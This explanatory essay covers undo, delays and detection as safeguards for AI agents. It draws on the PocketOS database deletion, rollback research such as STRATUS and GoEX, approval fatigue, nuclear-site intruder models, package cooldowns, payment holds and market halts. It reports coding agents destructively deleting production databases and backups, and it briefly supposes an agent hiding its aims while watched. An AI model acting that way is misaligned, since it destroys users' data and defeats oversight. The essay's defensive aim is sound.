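The deletion took nine seconds. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Jer Crane, the founder, spent hours with customers rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

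Early reports treated the loss of the intervening months as permanent. But Railway's chief executive stepped in and recovered the data about thirty hours after the deletion, according to Upsun, a competing host. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* adds that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway had off-site copies meant for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and the deletion had not touched them. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later cited this recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* when asking the company to look for a disaster copy of a different lost database.

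PocketOS's data was recoverable all along, but the company did not know this and could not have recovered the data alone. The deletion still should not count as reversible, because recovery depended on a chief executive's attention on a Sunday evening.

The same deletion would have been reversible if a person had made it on Railway's website. Railway kept volumes deleted there for 48 hours, but a deletion sent by a program through the company's programming interface took effect at once. An employee had explained this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Immediate deletion relies on the programmer having thought about the program's commands in advance, and that is no longer a safe assumption when an agent writes them as it goes. Railway has since extended the 48-hour wait to all deletions.

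In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 erased a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that deleted a cloud database together with its snapshots. He blames the tools rather than the agents, a view to be expected from a company that sells database tools. But the tools clearly mattered at PocketOS, which would have lost only some hours of data from the same wrong guess if its backups had been stored elsewhere.

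Railway's documentation now recommends using three kinds of backup together. Snapshots of a volume can restore data only to the same service in the same project. A continuous record of changes, kept in separate storage, lets the customer recreate the database as it was at any chosen moment, such as just before a mistaken deletion. The customer can store exported copies anywhere, including with another provider, and only these copies are fully under the customer's control.

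### How undo works for an agent

The simplest mechanism is the snapshot, a record of a system's whole state at one moment. Software takes a snapshot before the agent acts and restores it if the result is bad. Frequent snapshots used to slow an agent noticeably, but the slowdown is shrinking. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot after every command. On nine system-administration tasks, it added 1 per cent to the running time, compared with 20 per cent for full snapshots.

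Restoring a full snapshot also discards good work. Suppose the database company's agent wrongly merges two accounts at ten o'clock, and an employee corrects forty addresses at eleven. Restoring a snapshot from before ten removes the bad merge and all forty corrections. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this situation with 300 tasks, each with a change to undo and a later, legitimate change to keep. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. The best method tested was a snapshot of only the parts the unwanted change had affected, but it requires knowing exactly which parts those were.

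After a rollback, the agent's memory has to match the restored system. If the rollback removes a table the agent created, but the agent's record of the session still lists the table as finished, its next commands will rely on a table that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working context and its environment together, while keeping information from the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback itself, using a tool that accepts only a reason and cannot directly change anything. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores only an agent's long-term memory and does not try to reverse effects on outside services, so an agent restored this way could forget a payment it has already made.

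A staging area holds changes until someone accepts them. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files job reports and might overwrite a good record with a bad one. A second agent now puts new records into a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reject a change if it looks like a duplicate or an overwrite. Railway's 48-hour wait does much the same for deletions.

Databases offer transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. GoEX leaves a transaction open after the agent has acted so that the user can look at the result and then either commit the transaction, which makes the changes permanent, or cancel it. Cancelling is guaranteed to undo the changes, but other users may have to wait until the transaction ends.

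An agent that books a flight and a hotel cannot put both bookings into one transaction, because the two companies run separate systems. It needs compensating actions, which offset completed steps instead of erasing them. If the hotel is full, the agent cancels the flight and may have to pay a fee. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987 and called it a "saga". Each step has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), the agent system SagaLLM prepares these steps when it plans the work, so a language model determines how the system recovers.

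GoEX can also ask a language model to write the reverse of each action. For a database, it first tests the action and its reversal on a small artificial copy to check that the reversal works. For outside services, it records whether a reversal worked and uses that result the next time. Patil and colleagues describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong at most once. That seems reasonable for a chat message, but the first failure could involve a large payment. For applications that need a guarantee, developers can instead restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have checked.

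When an action cannot be undone, GoEX relies on what its designers call damage confinement. The system works out which service the user's request concerns and gives the agent credentials for that service only. An agent asked to send a chat message, for example, gets no access to the user's bank account. Patil and colleagues published GoEX as a design, without measurements of how well it works.

### Repairing a cloud service by trial and error

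Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the effect of undo. Their system repairs faults in cloud services without a human operator. It rejects any command that it could not reverse, or replaces it with one that it can, so that deleting a file becomes moving it to a backup volume. A repair then goes through four steps:

1. The software records the state of the service.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change anything.
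3. The software compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and machines out of action.
4. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Otherwise the changes stand.

Chen and colleagues prove that no completed repair attempt can leave the service in a worse state than the original fault did. They assume that the undo always restores the recorded state exactly, which they concede is hard to achieve when a service interacts with outside systems. The proof also does not cover what happens during a repair. In one of their examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would notice. A repair that silently lost some old records might also pass as a success, because severity counts only alerts, commitments and machines.

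With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved two when allowed only one attempt per problem, and three when allowed to retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Retrying alone helped little because each failed repair tended to leave the service harder to fix. The full system took about 13 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

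A test of thirteen problems is small. In eight problems from another benchmark, STRATUS cleared the artificial faults by restarting the affected parts, which would not have fixed a persistent fault. There are reports from real operations for other repair agents, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that all of them come from the operators that built the agents.

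### When the agent does not know what it did

Undoing actions requires knowing which ones took effect. Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription. The payment company takes the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error, tries again and charges the customer a second time.

Sah and colleagues tested how agents cope when the confirmation of an action is lost. They ran each task twice under the same settings, once normally and once without the confirmation. In the main study of 2,880 such pairs, the agents completed 84 per cent of the tasks in the normal runs. Without the confirmation, they completed only 47 per cent of the tasks they had completed normally. In 53 per cent of runs, agents that simply tried again repeated an action that had already taken effect.

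The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a server detect and ignore a repeated request. It worked every time on the three tasks whose servers supported it. But most of the 12 tasks in the study used servers that did not, so adding keys raised the overall recovery rate only from 43 to 53 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Recovery again depended heavily on the agent's surroundings, since the same agent with the same key recovered perfectly on one server and charged twice on another.

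The main study used two small, older models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal work and recovery in newer commercial models. Developers have put little work into the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that can reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment, were even rarer.

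### Asking before a step that nobody can undo

Patil and colleagues argue that people usually find it easier to judge a result than a proposal. A user can see that a folder is in the wrong place, but may not understand the command that would move it. They would therefore let agents act first and have people check afterwards when the action can be undone. An email to a customer cannot be undone, so the check has to happen before it is sent.

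That confirmation has to come from a person. Railway's interface required no confirmation before deleting PocketOS's volume, according to Techzine. But a confirmation request sent to whoever issued the command would have gone to the agent, and an agent that believed it was deleting a test volume would presumably have approved it.

People do not always consider the question either. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from reviewing many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. This alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine. But suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and a programmer answers a hundred a day. She will meet a dangerous one about every two weeks and have only a few seconds to recognise it.

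In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. This share rose above 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

People would probably give better answers if agents asked them fewer questions. The same study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before those actions, a person who now answers 500 requests would answer four. But the estimate relied on a language model that rated each action from its description, and a description would not have shown that PocketOS's backups were on the volume the agent was about to delete. A company that wants to use this rule therefore has to find out for itself which actions it can reverse.

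Confinement also reduces how often an agent asks for permission, since it can do little harm in a closed-off part of the computer. Anthropic said in 2025 that this had cut permission requests by 84 per cent among its own staff. A second model can also answer the requests in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, such a model missed about one in six of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task. A tired person may do worse, but that miss rate is too high for actions that nobody can undo.

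### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of being able to change a decision later, such as whether to build over a valley. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is gone. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an additional value, because they can act on what they learn. A calculation that compares only the average benefits of building and preserving omits this value and favours building too often.

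The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to release an AI system. Suppose the system has a 0.9 probability of being harmless, and a harmless system is worth 10. If the release is irreversible and the system proves harmful, the damage is 60. The developer could wait until tests show whether the system is harmful, but the delay lowers the gain from a harmless system to 8. Or it could release the system in a way that allows a recall, and a harmful system would then do damage of 5 before being recalled.

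| Choice | Harmless (probability 0.9) | Harmful (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release now | 10 | −60 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 |
| Waiting for the truth | 8 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Reversible release now | 10 | −5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |

An irreversible release has a positive expected value, so a developer who considered nothing else would go ahead. Waiting is worth 7.2, more than twice as much, entirely because of what the developer learns. If it waited and learned nothing, a later release would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2, less than releasing at once. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between 7.2 and 1.2 quasi-option value. With these numbers, an immediate irreversible release beats waiting only if the probability of harm is below about 3 per cent.

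The reversible release does best because its benefits start immediately and the recall limits the damage. It is worth 9 − 0.1h, where h is the harm done before the recall, so waiting is better once h exceeds 18. This assumes that the recall works. If it sometimes fails and the full damage of 60 follows, waiting is better once the failure rate exceeds about 24 per cent. PocketOS would have exceeded that threshold, because its normal means of recovery failed completely. Withdrawing a whole model is harder than restoring a table, so a developer should not assume that a recall will work.

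Waiting is not always possible or useful. Some faults appear only when many people use a system, so the developer may learn very little about them from tests before release. A small, reversible release can be the only way to find them. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients whom a medical system would have helped during the delay.

### Whether undo makes people careless

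One objection is that people who can undo a mistake will take less care to avoid it. Scott Sagan's example of overcompensation, the Challenger managers who counted on a second rubber ring, suggests that this can happen. GoEX is designed so that its users check less beforehand. STRATUS also relies heavily on its undo mechanism and retried at least once in more than 80 per cent of the problems.

There is little direct evidence about people who supervise agents. Anthropic's figures partly fit the objection, because experienced users approve fewer actions individually. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which looks more like a change in how they supervise than a loss of interest. The study did not compare people with and without an undo function, so it cannot settle the question. Drivers are a better-studied comparison.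 Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people who felt safer in their cars would drive more dangerously, but a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

Carelessness would also have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of undo. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's mistakes are deletions, which the company can reverse completely, and the tenth is an email to the wrong person. If all the mistakes are equally harmful, undo removes nine-tenths of the harm, and mistakes would have to become more than ten times as frequent to leave the company worse off. But any lapse in attention would increase the number of misdirected emails, which undo can't fix. The danger is greatest if people get used to undoing deletions and then treat emails the same way.

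It would help to decide separately, for each type of action, how much freedom an agent gets. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that an agent's autonomy should depend on how well the firm can recover from the agent's mistakes. The database company could let its agent merge accounts freely once an employee has successfully reversed a merge, but still require approval for every email.

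Relying on undo also requires someone to check the results. Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) describes a commercial product that reverses agents' changes. It repeats the vendor's example of a price-quoting agent that cut the link between a deal and a customer's account without triggering an alert. The company could have restored the link in moments, but only after someone noticed it was missing, and by then the snapshot containing it might have expired.

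## Delay, detection and response

The database company's one-day wait before erasing data helps only if someone notices a wrong deletion and reverses it in time. Designers of guarded nuclear sites have similarly been calculating the odds of detecting an intruder and responding in time since the 1970s.

### The intruder and the guards

Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which estimates the probability that guards will reach an intruder before he finishes what he came to do. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes the method as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator.

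The method divides the intruder's route into tasks, such as crossing a yard or breaking a lock. Each task has an average duration and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration varies. Some tasks begin at a sensor. For sensor number i, the probability of an alarm is

P(Aᵢ) = P(Dᵢ) × P(C),

where P(Dᵢ) is the probability that the sensor detects the intruder and P(C) is the probability that the message reaches the guards.

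An alarm is useful only if the intruder still needs more time than the guards do. Let μ be the intruder's average remaining time minus the guards' average response time, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. If both times follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and do not affect each other, the probability that the guards arrive in time is the probability that a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is above zero. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, use an approximation that a calculator can handle:

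P(R | Aᵢ) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ)).

The probability of interrupting the intruder is then

P(I) = P(A₁) P(R | A₁) + (1 − P(A₁)) P(A₂) P(R | A₂) + (1 − P(A₁)) (1 − P(A₂)) P(A₃) P(R | A₃) + …

Each term is the probability that one particular sensor raises the first alarm and that the guards then arrive in time.

Bennett and Sasser's main example is a saboteur who breaks into a building to destroy a vital component.

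| Task | Average minutes | Sensor at the start (detection probability) | Minutes left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 2.0 | None | 10.6 |
| Cross the first half of the yard | 1.0 | None | 8.6 |
| Cross the second half | 1.0 | Camera (0.3) | 7.6 |
| Break through the outer door | 3.0 | None | 6.6 |
| Walk to the inner door | 0.5 | Outer-door sensor (0.97) | 3.6 |
| Break through the inner door | 3.0 | None | 3.1 |
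| Reach and destroy the component | 0.1 | Inner-door sensor (0.97) | 0.1 |

The guards take four minutes on average to arrive, and nine alarms in ten reach them. The camera detects the saboteur with probability 0.3, so it alerts the guards with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and they then almost always arrive in time. The two door sensors almost never miss him, but they trigger later. When the outer-door sensor triggers, he needs only another 3.6 minutes. Guards alerted at that point arrive before he finishes in about 13 per cent of cases, and only because the durations vary. The inner-door sensor triggers six seconds before he finishes, which is far too late. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.128, or about 0.35, so the saboteur succeeds nearly two times in three.

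The formula also shows which improvements would help. Bennett and Sasser calculated the first three results in the next table, and the others follow from the same data.

| Change | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| The camera detects with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3 | 0.75 |
| The guards respond in two minutes instead of four | 0.91 |
| One more minute of delay just after the outer-door sensor | 0.88 |
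| One more minute of delay between the camera and that sensor | 0.35 |
| One more minute of delay at the fence | 0.35 |

(The figure of 0.88 uses the exact normal distribution. The calculator's approximation gives 0.87.)

A stronger fence delays the saboteur as long as a stronger inner door, but the extra delay doesn't help because nobody has detected him yet. Extra time between the camera and the outer door doesn't help either, since guards who respond to the camera already have 3.6 minutes to spare. More delay behind the outer door helps only up to a point. In about 9 per cent of attempts neither of the first two sensors produces an alarm, so the probability that the guards arrive in time stays near 0.91 until the delay behind the inner door is long enough for them to get there.

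In Bennett and Sasser's second example, a thief takes nuclear material from the same building and has to get out. The guards interrupt him with probability 0.91, even with a four-minute response. His inner door takes five minutes to open instead of three, and his escape adds several more. Either the slower door or the escape alone would, on average, give guards who respond to the outer-door sensor enough time to interrupt him.

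### The critical detection point

The table of improvements follows from a simple inequality. Suppose the whole route takes time T, the first alarm comes at time t after the start, and the guards need time R. They arrive before the intruder finishes if t + R < T, which means

t < T − R.

The critical detection point, T − R, is the last moment at which detection still leaves enough time for the response. In the sabotage example, it comes 10.6 − 4.0 = 6.6 minutes after the start, while the saboteur is still working on the outer door. The outer-door sensor triggers at 7.0 minutes, which is 0.4 minutes too late.

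Adding a minute of delay at the fence moves the critical detection point to 7.6 minutes, but it also moves the sensor's alarm to 8.0 minutes, so the alarm is still too late by the same margin. Adding the minute behind the sensor instead moves only the critical detection point, so the alarm at 7.0 minutes comes in time. Cutting the response time to two minutes moves the critical detection point to 8.6 minutes. Designers should therefore put detection as early as possible and delay after it. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, accordingly starts counting delay at the first point of detection.

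The handbook also says that the total delay should generally equal the guards' response time. If both figures are averages, that delay is too short, because μ is zero and the guards lose half the races. In the sabotage example, they would need an average margin of about 0.6 minutes to win 95 per cent of the races that begin at the outer door. Tsvetkov accounts for variation in the guards' and intruders' times by simulating them for each scenario, then calculating the probability that the guards take too long after the critical detection point.

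Bennett warned from the start that the method is only as good as the user's choice of routes and data. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, point out that it analyses one route at a time, so a high score for one route does not show that a site is well protected if an intruder can take another. They studied intruders who first break into the computer network that controls the sensors and locks, which can reduce detection or delay to zero at several points at once. They also distinguish interrupting an intruder from defeating him, so the probability that the system works is the probability that the guards interrupt him multiplied by the probability that they then defeat him.

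The formula assumes that each alarm has an independent chance of reaching the guards. That assumption fails if one broken radio link would silence all three sensors, which is called a common-cause failure. In that case, with a two-minute response, the probability of interruption falls from 0.91 to 0.88, and adding sensors could not raise it above 0.9. The inputs are also uncertain. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, replaced the fixed values with probability distributions and ran the calculation 5,000 times, which gives a range of results instead of a single number that may look more exact than it is.

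### Time-based security

Computer security has its own version of the inequality. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out a model in which a system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds out, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. Here P is a time rather than a probability. Unlike the Sandia method, the formula has a single deadline and no variation, so it suits quick estimates.

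Schwartau illustrates how protection, detection and response times relate with a jewellery shop. Robbers smash the window, an alarm goes off within a second, and they expect the police to take two minutes. An ordinary window provides no protection time, so the shop is exposed for the detection time plus the response time (D + R), or 121 seconds. A window that held out for longer than that would make the shop secure. On computer networks, nobody can reliably measure how long the protection will last. Times Higher Education reports that Schwartau advises network defenders to concentrate on faster detection and reaction, and to measure risk by exposure time, the time an intruder has to do damage undisturbed.

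The reaction time has to include the hours when nobody is on duty. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of a hijacked Ethiopian airliner landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort, because the Swiss air force did not start work until eight. In *The Speed of Security* (2003), the security specialist Bruce Schneier replied to a consultancy that had advised against intrusion detection systems, partly because they needed monitoring around the clock. He agreed that they needed it, but thought companies should find a cheap and effective way to provide it, since doing without the systems would not remove the threat.

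AI agents can do damage much faster than people can respond. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds. Even if an alarm had gone off immediately, a reviewer who needed three hours to open it, understand it and act would have taken more than a thousand times as long as the deletion. To satisfy the inequality, a company must either delay the action for hours or let software respond.

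Suppose the database company holds each deletion for a fixed time, and a monitor flags eight in ten wrong deletions when the hold begins. A reviewer takes three hours on average to cancel a flagged deletion, with a standard deviation of one hour. The Sandia formula, with the exact normal distribution, gives the proportion of wrong deletions that the reviewer stops.

| Length of the hold | Wrong deletions stopped |
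|---|---|
| None | Practically none |
| 2 hours | 13% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 6 hours | 80% |
| 24 hours | 80% |

After six hours, only a better monitor would help. Real response times don't fit the bell curve neatly, because an alarm on a Friday evening may wait until Monday. A 24-hour hold that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday would then end before anyone looked at the alarm, so the company should count the hold in working hours or pay someone to be on call.

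Slow detection can make a hold useless. If the monitor sends one report a day, a deletion made just after one report will not appear until the next, 24 hours later, and by then a one-day hold has ended. The hold has to be longer than the interval between checks plus the response time, which in this case is 24 plus 3, or 27 hours.

When the agent does damage gradually, the expected loss is the rate of damage multiplied by D + R. An agent that can delete 50 records a second would erase 540,000 in three hours. A cap of 100 deletions an hour would reduce that to 300, with the same monitor and reviewer.

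The other solution is to respond faster. A program can suspend an agent's credentials within a second of an alarm, but it will also suspend agents that have done nothing wrong. It therefore helps if the program stops the process immediately, in a way that is easy to reverse, and a person decides later whether to resume it. Payment holds and trading halts work this way, whereas software developers who wait before installing new packages delay all of them, suspicious or not.

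### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs contain packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). An attacker who steals a package author's password can publish a malicious version, and automatic update tools may install it in thousands of projects within minutes. Many developers now protect themselves with a cooldown, installing a new version only after it has been public for some days. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the aim is to give people back the chance to intervene in attacks that run automatically.

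William Woodruff, a security engineer, published the best-known evidence in November 2025. In eight of the ten such attacks he examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes him as saying that a 7-day wait would have kept most of the attacks from reaching end users, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one.

A later list in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) overlaps with Woodruff's and allows a rough comparison of different waits. The malicious code was available for 30 minutes to four hours in five of the ten attacks, about a day in two, three days in one, five weeks in one and four months in one. A one-day wait would have outlasted five attacks, possibly seven. A three-day wait would have outlasted at least seven, and a wait of either one or two weeks would have outlasted eight.

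In an attack on Nx, a popular development tool, detection took much longer than the response. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, attackers published malicious versions of Nx at 22:32 on 26 August 2025. Someone alerted the package registry npm more than four hours later, at 02:44, and npm removed the malicious versions within an hour. By then, thousands of developers had already lost passwords and keys. Anyone who had waited a day before installing the new versions would have been safe.

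GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, made a three-day wait before updates the default in its update tool, Dependabot, in July 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026 and says the wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The company presents three days as a compromise between waiting out the dangerous period and delivering updates promptly.

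These counts are limited as evidence because they include only attacks that somebody found, and mostly ones that became well known. Registries no longer offer the malicious versions, so researchers have to work from public reports, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) did to reconstruct 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. Attacks can also stay hidden for years. No practical wait would have helped against a password-stealing package mentioned in *CHASE* (2026), which was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and reached 37,100 downloads.

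The counts also come from attacks by people who expected their targets to update quickly. *on dependency cooldowns* rightly objects that nobody knows how attackers would behave if waiting became normal. The figure of eight in ten is an estimate of how much a wait would have protected one careful developer in the past, and that protection could shrink as more developers wait.

Nobody has yet compared the infection rates of projects that wait before updating their dependencies and projects that don't. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined the settings of 1,462 popular projects before the wait became the default. They found that 135 had adopted a wait, most often of seven days, but left its effectiveness to future studies. More than half of the adoptions made purely for security followed a warning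 from an automatic checking tool. One project had mistyped the name of the setting, so its updates were not delayed.

### If everyone waits

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that developers who wait to install new versions of a dependency rely on other people getting hacked first. If everyone waited, a malicious version would sit unused for a week and then reach everyone at the same time.

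How serious this is depends on who discovers the malicious code. Suppose developers install a package 1,000 times an hour and someone notices the problem after 4,000 installations on average, so discovery takes four hours. If 90% of developers wait three days before installing, installations fall to 100 an hour and discovery takes 40 hours, so those who waited avoid the malicious version. If 99% wait, installations fall to 10 an hour and discovery would take 400 hours at that rate, but those who waited start installing the malicious version after 72 hours. In each case about 4,000 machines install it before anyone notices, so waiting changes which machines are affected but not how many.

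Now suppose that a scanner finds the malicious code after four hours, however many people have installed it. The number of victims falls from 4,000 to 400 if nine in ten people wait, and to 40 if 99 in 100 do. Waiting reduces the total harm only to the extent that detection doesn't depend on victims.

Woodruff's argument relies on this second kind of detection, by security companies that examine new releases while everyone else waits. There is some evidence that it works. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial in which a program scanned 91,949 PyPI packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with only two false alarms a day for people to check. The trial can't show how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

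The free-rider essay proposes moving the wait into the registry. An upload queue would hold every new version for some days before distributing it, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it while nobody else could install it by accident. The registry could also notify a package's authors of each waiting version, which would alert them to any they hadn't made. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has long held new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who never change their settings. But it would also remove the early users who sometimes discover faults, so the registry would have to make sure that somebody was examining the queued versions.

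If many companies use the same AI agent and all delay its new version by a week without testing it, they only postpone the first failure. If one company ran the new version on a copy of its database during that week, it could find the fault without losing any customer's records, and the others would then have a reason to wait.

### Fixes that should not wait

Updates also repair security flaws, so waiting to install them leaves those flaws open for longer. *YUL* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, notes that when a developer installs an outdated package, the project runs on it until someone merges the update, and during that time it may contain flaws that attackers already exploit. A seven-day wait could make such a project less safe.

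Systems that delay new package versions usually exempt security fixes. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates still go out immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, lifts the wait automatically if the version a project already uses has a known flaw. Both designs compare the risk of the new version with the risk of the old one, which a fixed wait does not. But an exemption depends on a trustworthy process for deciding what counts as a security fix, and *on dependency cooldowns* expresses doubt that this process would withstand an attacker.

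How much a few days matter also depends on whether anyone knows about the flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that half of the npm vulnerabilities it studied became public about 71 months or more after the first affected version appeared. A week's wait will therefore reveal very few accidental flaws in new code, and Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* warns that such flaws would outlast any cooldown. For most of those 71 months, an extra week of exposure also adds little danger, because few people know where the flaw is. The danger rises sharply on publication, when attackers can read about the flaw too, so the exemption has to work then.

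AI agents raise the same conflict when a company uses them for urgent work. If an agent finds that customers' records are exposed on the internet, a four-hour hold on all its actions leaves them exposed for four more hours. The company could instead hold only the actions that nobody can undo, and let the agent close access immediately because an employee can reopen it later.

### Opponents who can wait

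A patient opponent can outlast a delay. GitHub acknowledges that its three-day wait does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own authors. In 2024, malicious code in xz, a compression program used in many Linux systems, remained available for about five weeks. It was discovered partly by luck, because it made a system run more slowly than expected.

A delay gives scanners and reviewers more time to find malicious code while it is dormant. Against a patient attacker, a longer delay helps only if it is combined with such an inspection, because waiting for damage won't reveal code that hasn't acted yet. Linux distributions usually have a maintainer review a new version of a system package before users can install it. *package managers need to cool down* describes cooldowns as an attempt to add a similar review period to registries that never had one.

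An agent that has misread its instructions will issue the wrong command whether or not the company holds the command for six hours, so a delay should remain equally effective with repeated use. But an agent deliberately concealing its aims could behave well for as long as it expected people to be watching. The company would then gain little from a longer hold unless its monitor could recognise harmful preparations before the last step.

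### Holding suspicious payments

In payment fraud, criminals often persuade people to send them money, then move it on within minutes. A British bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the business day after it receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, the law has allowed it to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must use the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

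The effect of this power is hard to measure because, in the same month, British regulators began to require banks to reimburse most victims of such fraud, which gave the banks a second reason to stop it. The United States allows a better comparison because states introduced similar laws at different times. Those laws let financial firms delay suspicious withdrawals from older customers' accounts and protect staff who report their suspicions. Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared states before and after the change and found that suspected cases of exploitation fell by a few per cent. Part of that reduction may come from the reporting rules rather than the holds.

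A hold also gives a victim time to reconsider, but she may still trust the fraudster and assure the bank that the payment is genuine. The response then fails even though detection and delay both worked.

The main side effect is that some legitimate payments are delayed too. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the bank's software flags 80 per cent of fraudulent payments and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, it flags 800 fraudulent and 9,990 legitimate ones, so the bank delays more than 12 honest customers for every fraud it has a chance to stop. Some of those customers may be buying a house or paying wages that day. But if the bank delayed every payment, it would hold up 999 honest customers for each fraudulent payment.

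Delaying every software update is reasonable because most updates are not urgent. Where delay causes serious problems, as with payments, choosing what to hold matters more than how long to hold it. AI agents take both kinds of action. A company might hold every deletion of customer records for a day, because nobody needs it done sooner, but hold a refund only if it is unusually large or goes to a new account.

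### Stopping the market

Stock exchanges use delays to counter panics. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The pause is meant to give traders time to check the news, correct mistakes and find buyers.

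A pause can be very short if the people or programs that have to respond are ready. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard in Chicago stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many of the buyers were computers, which could react in that time, whereas a committee would have needed a longer pause.

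Longer halts have had mixed results. In a 1994 study, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when a share had moved by a similar amount but trading had continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than in the comparison periods, and prices were 50 to 115 per cent more volatile. Exchanges tend to halt shares when there is important news, and the comparison may not have fully removed that difference. Still, the study does not support the idea that halting a share calms trading in it.

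The market-wide halts of March 2020 went better. Trading stopped four times in eight trading days as the pandemic spread, and the index did not go on to fall by 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped design the system they were judging, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

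China's experience was much worse. From the start of January 2016, a rule there stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 4 January the index reached the first threshold in the early afternoon, and the second only a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading.

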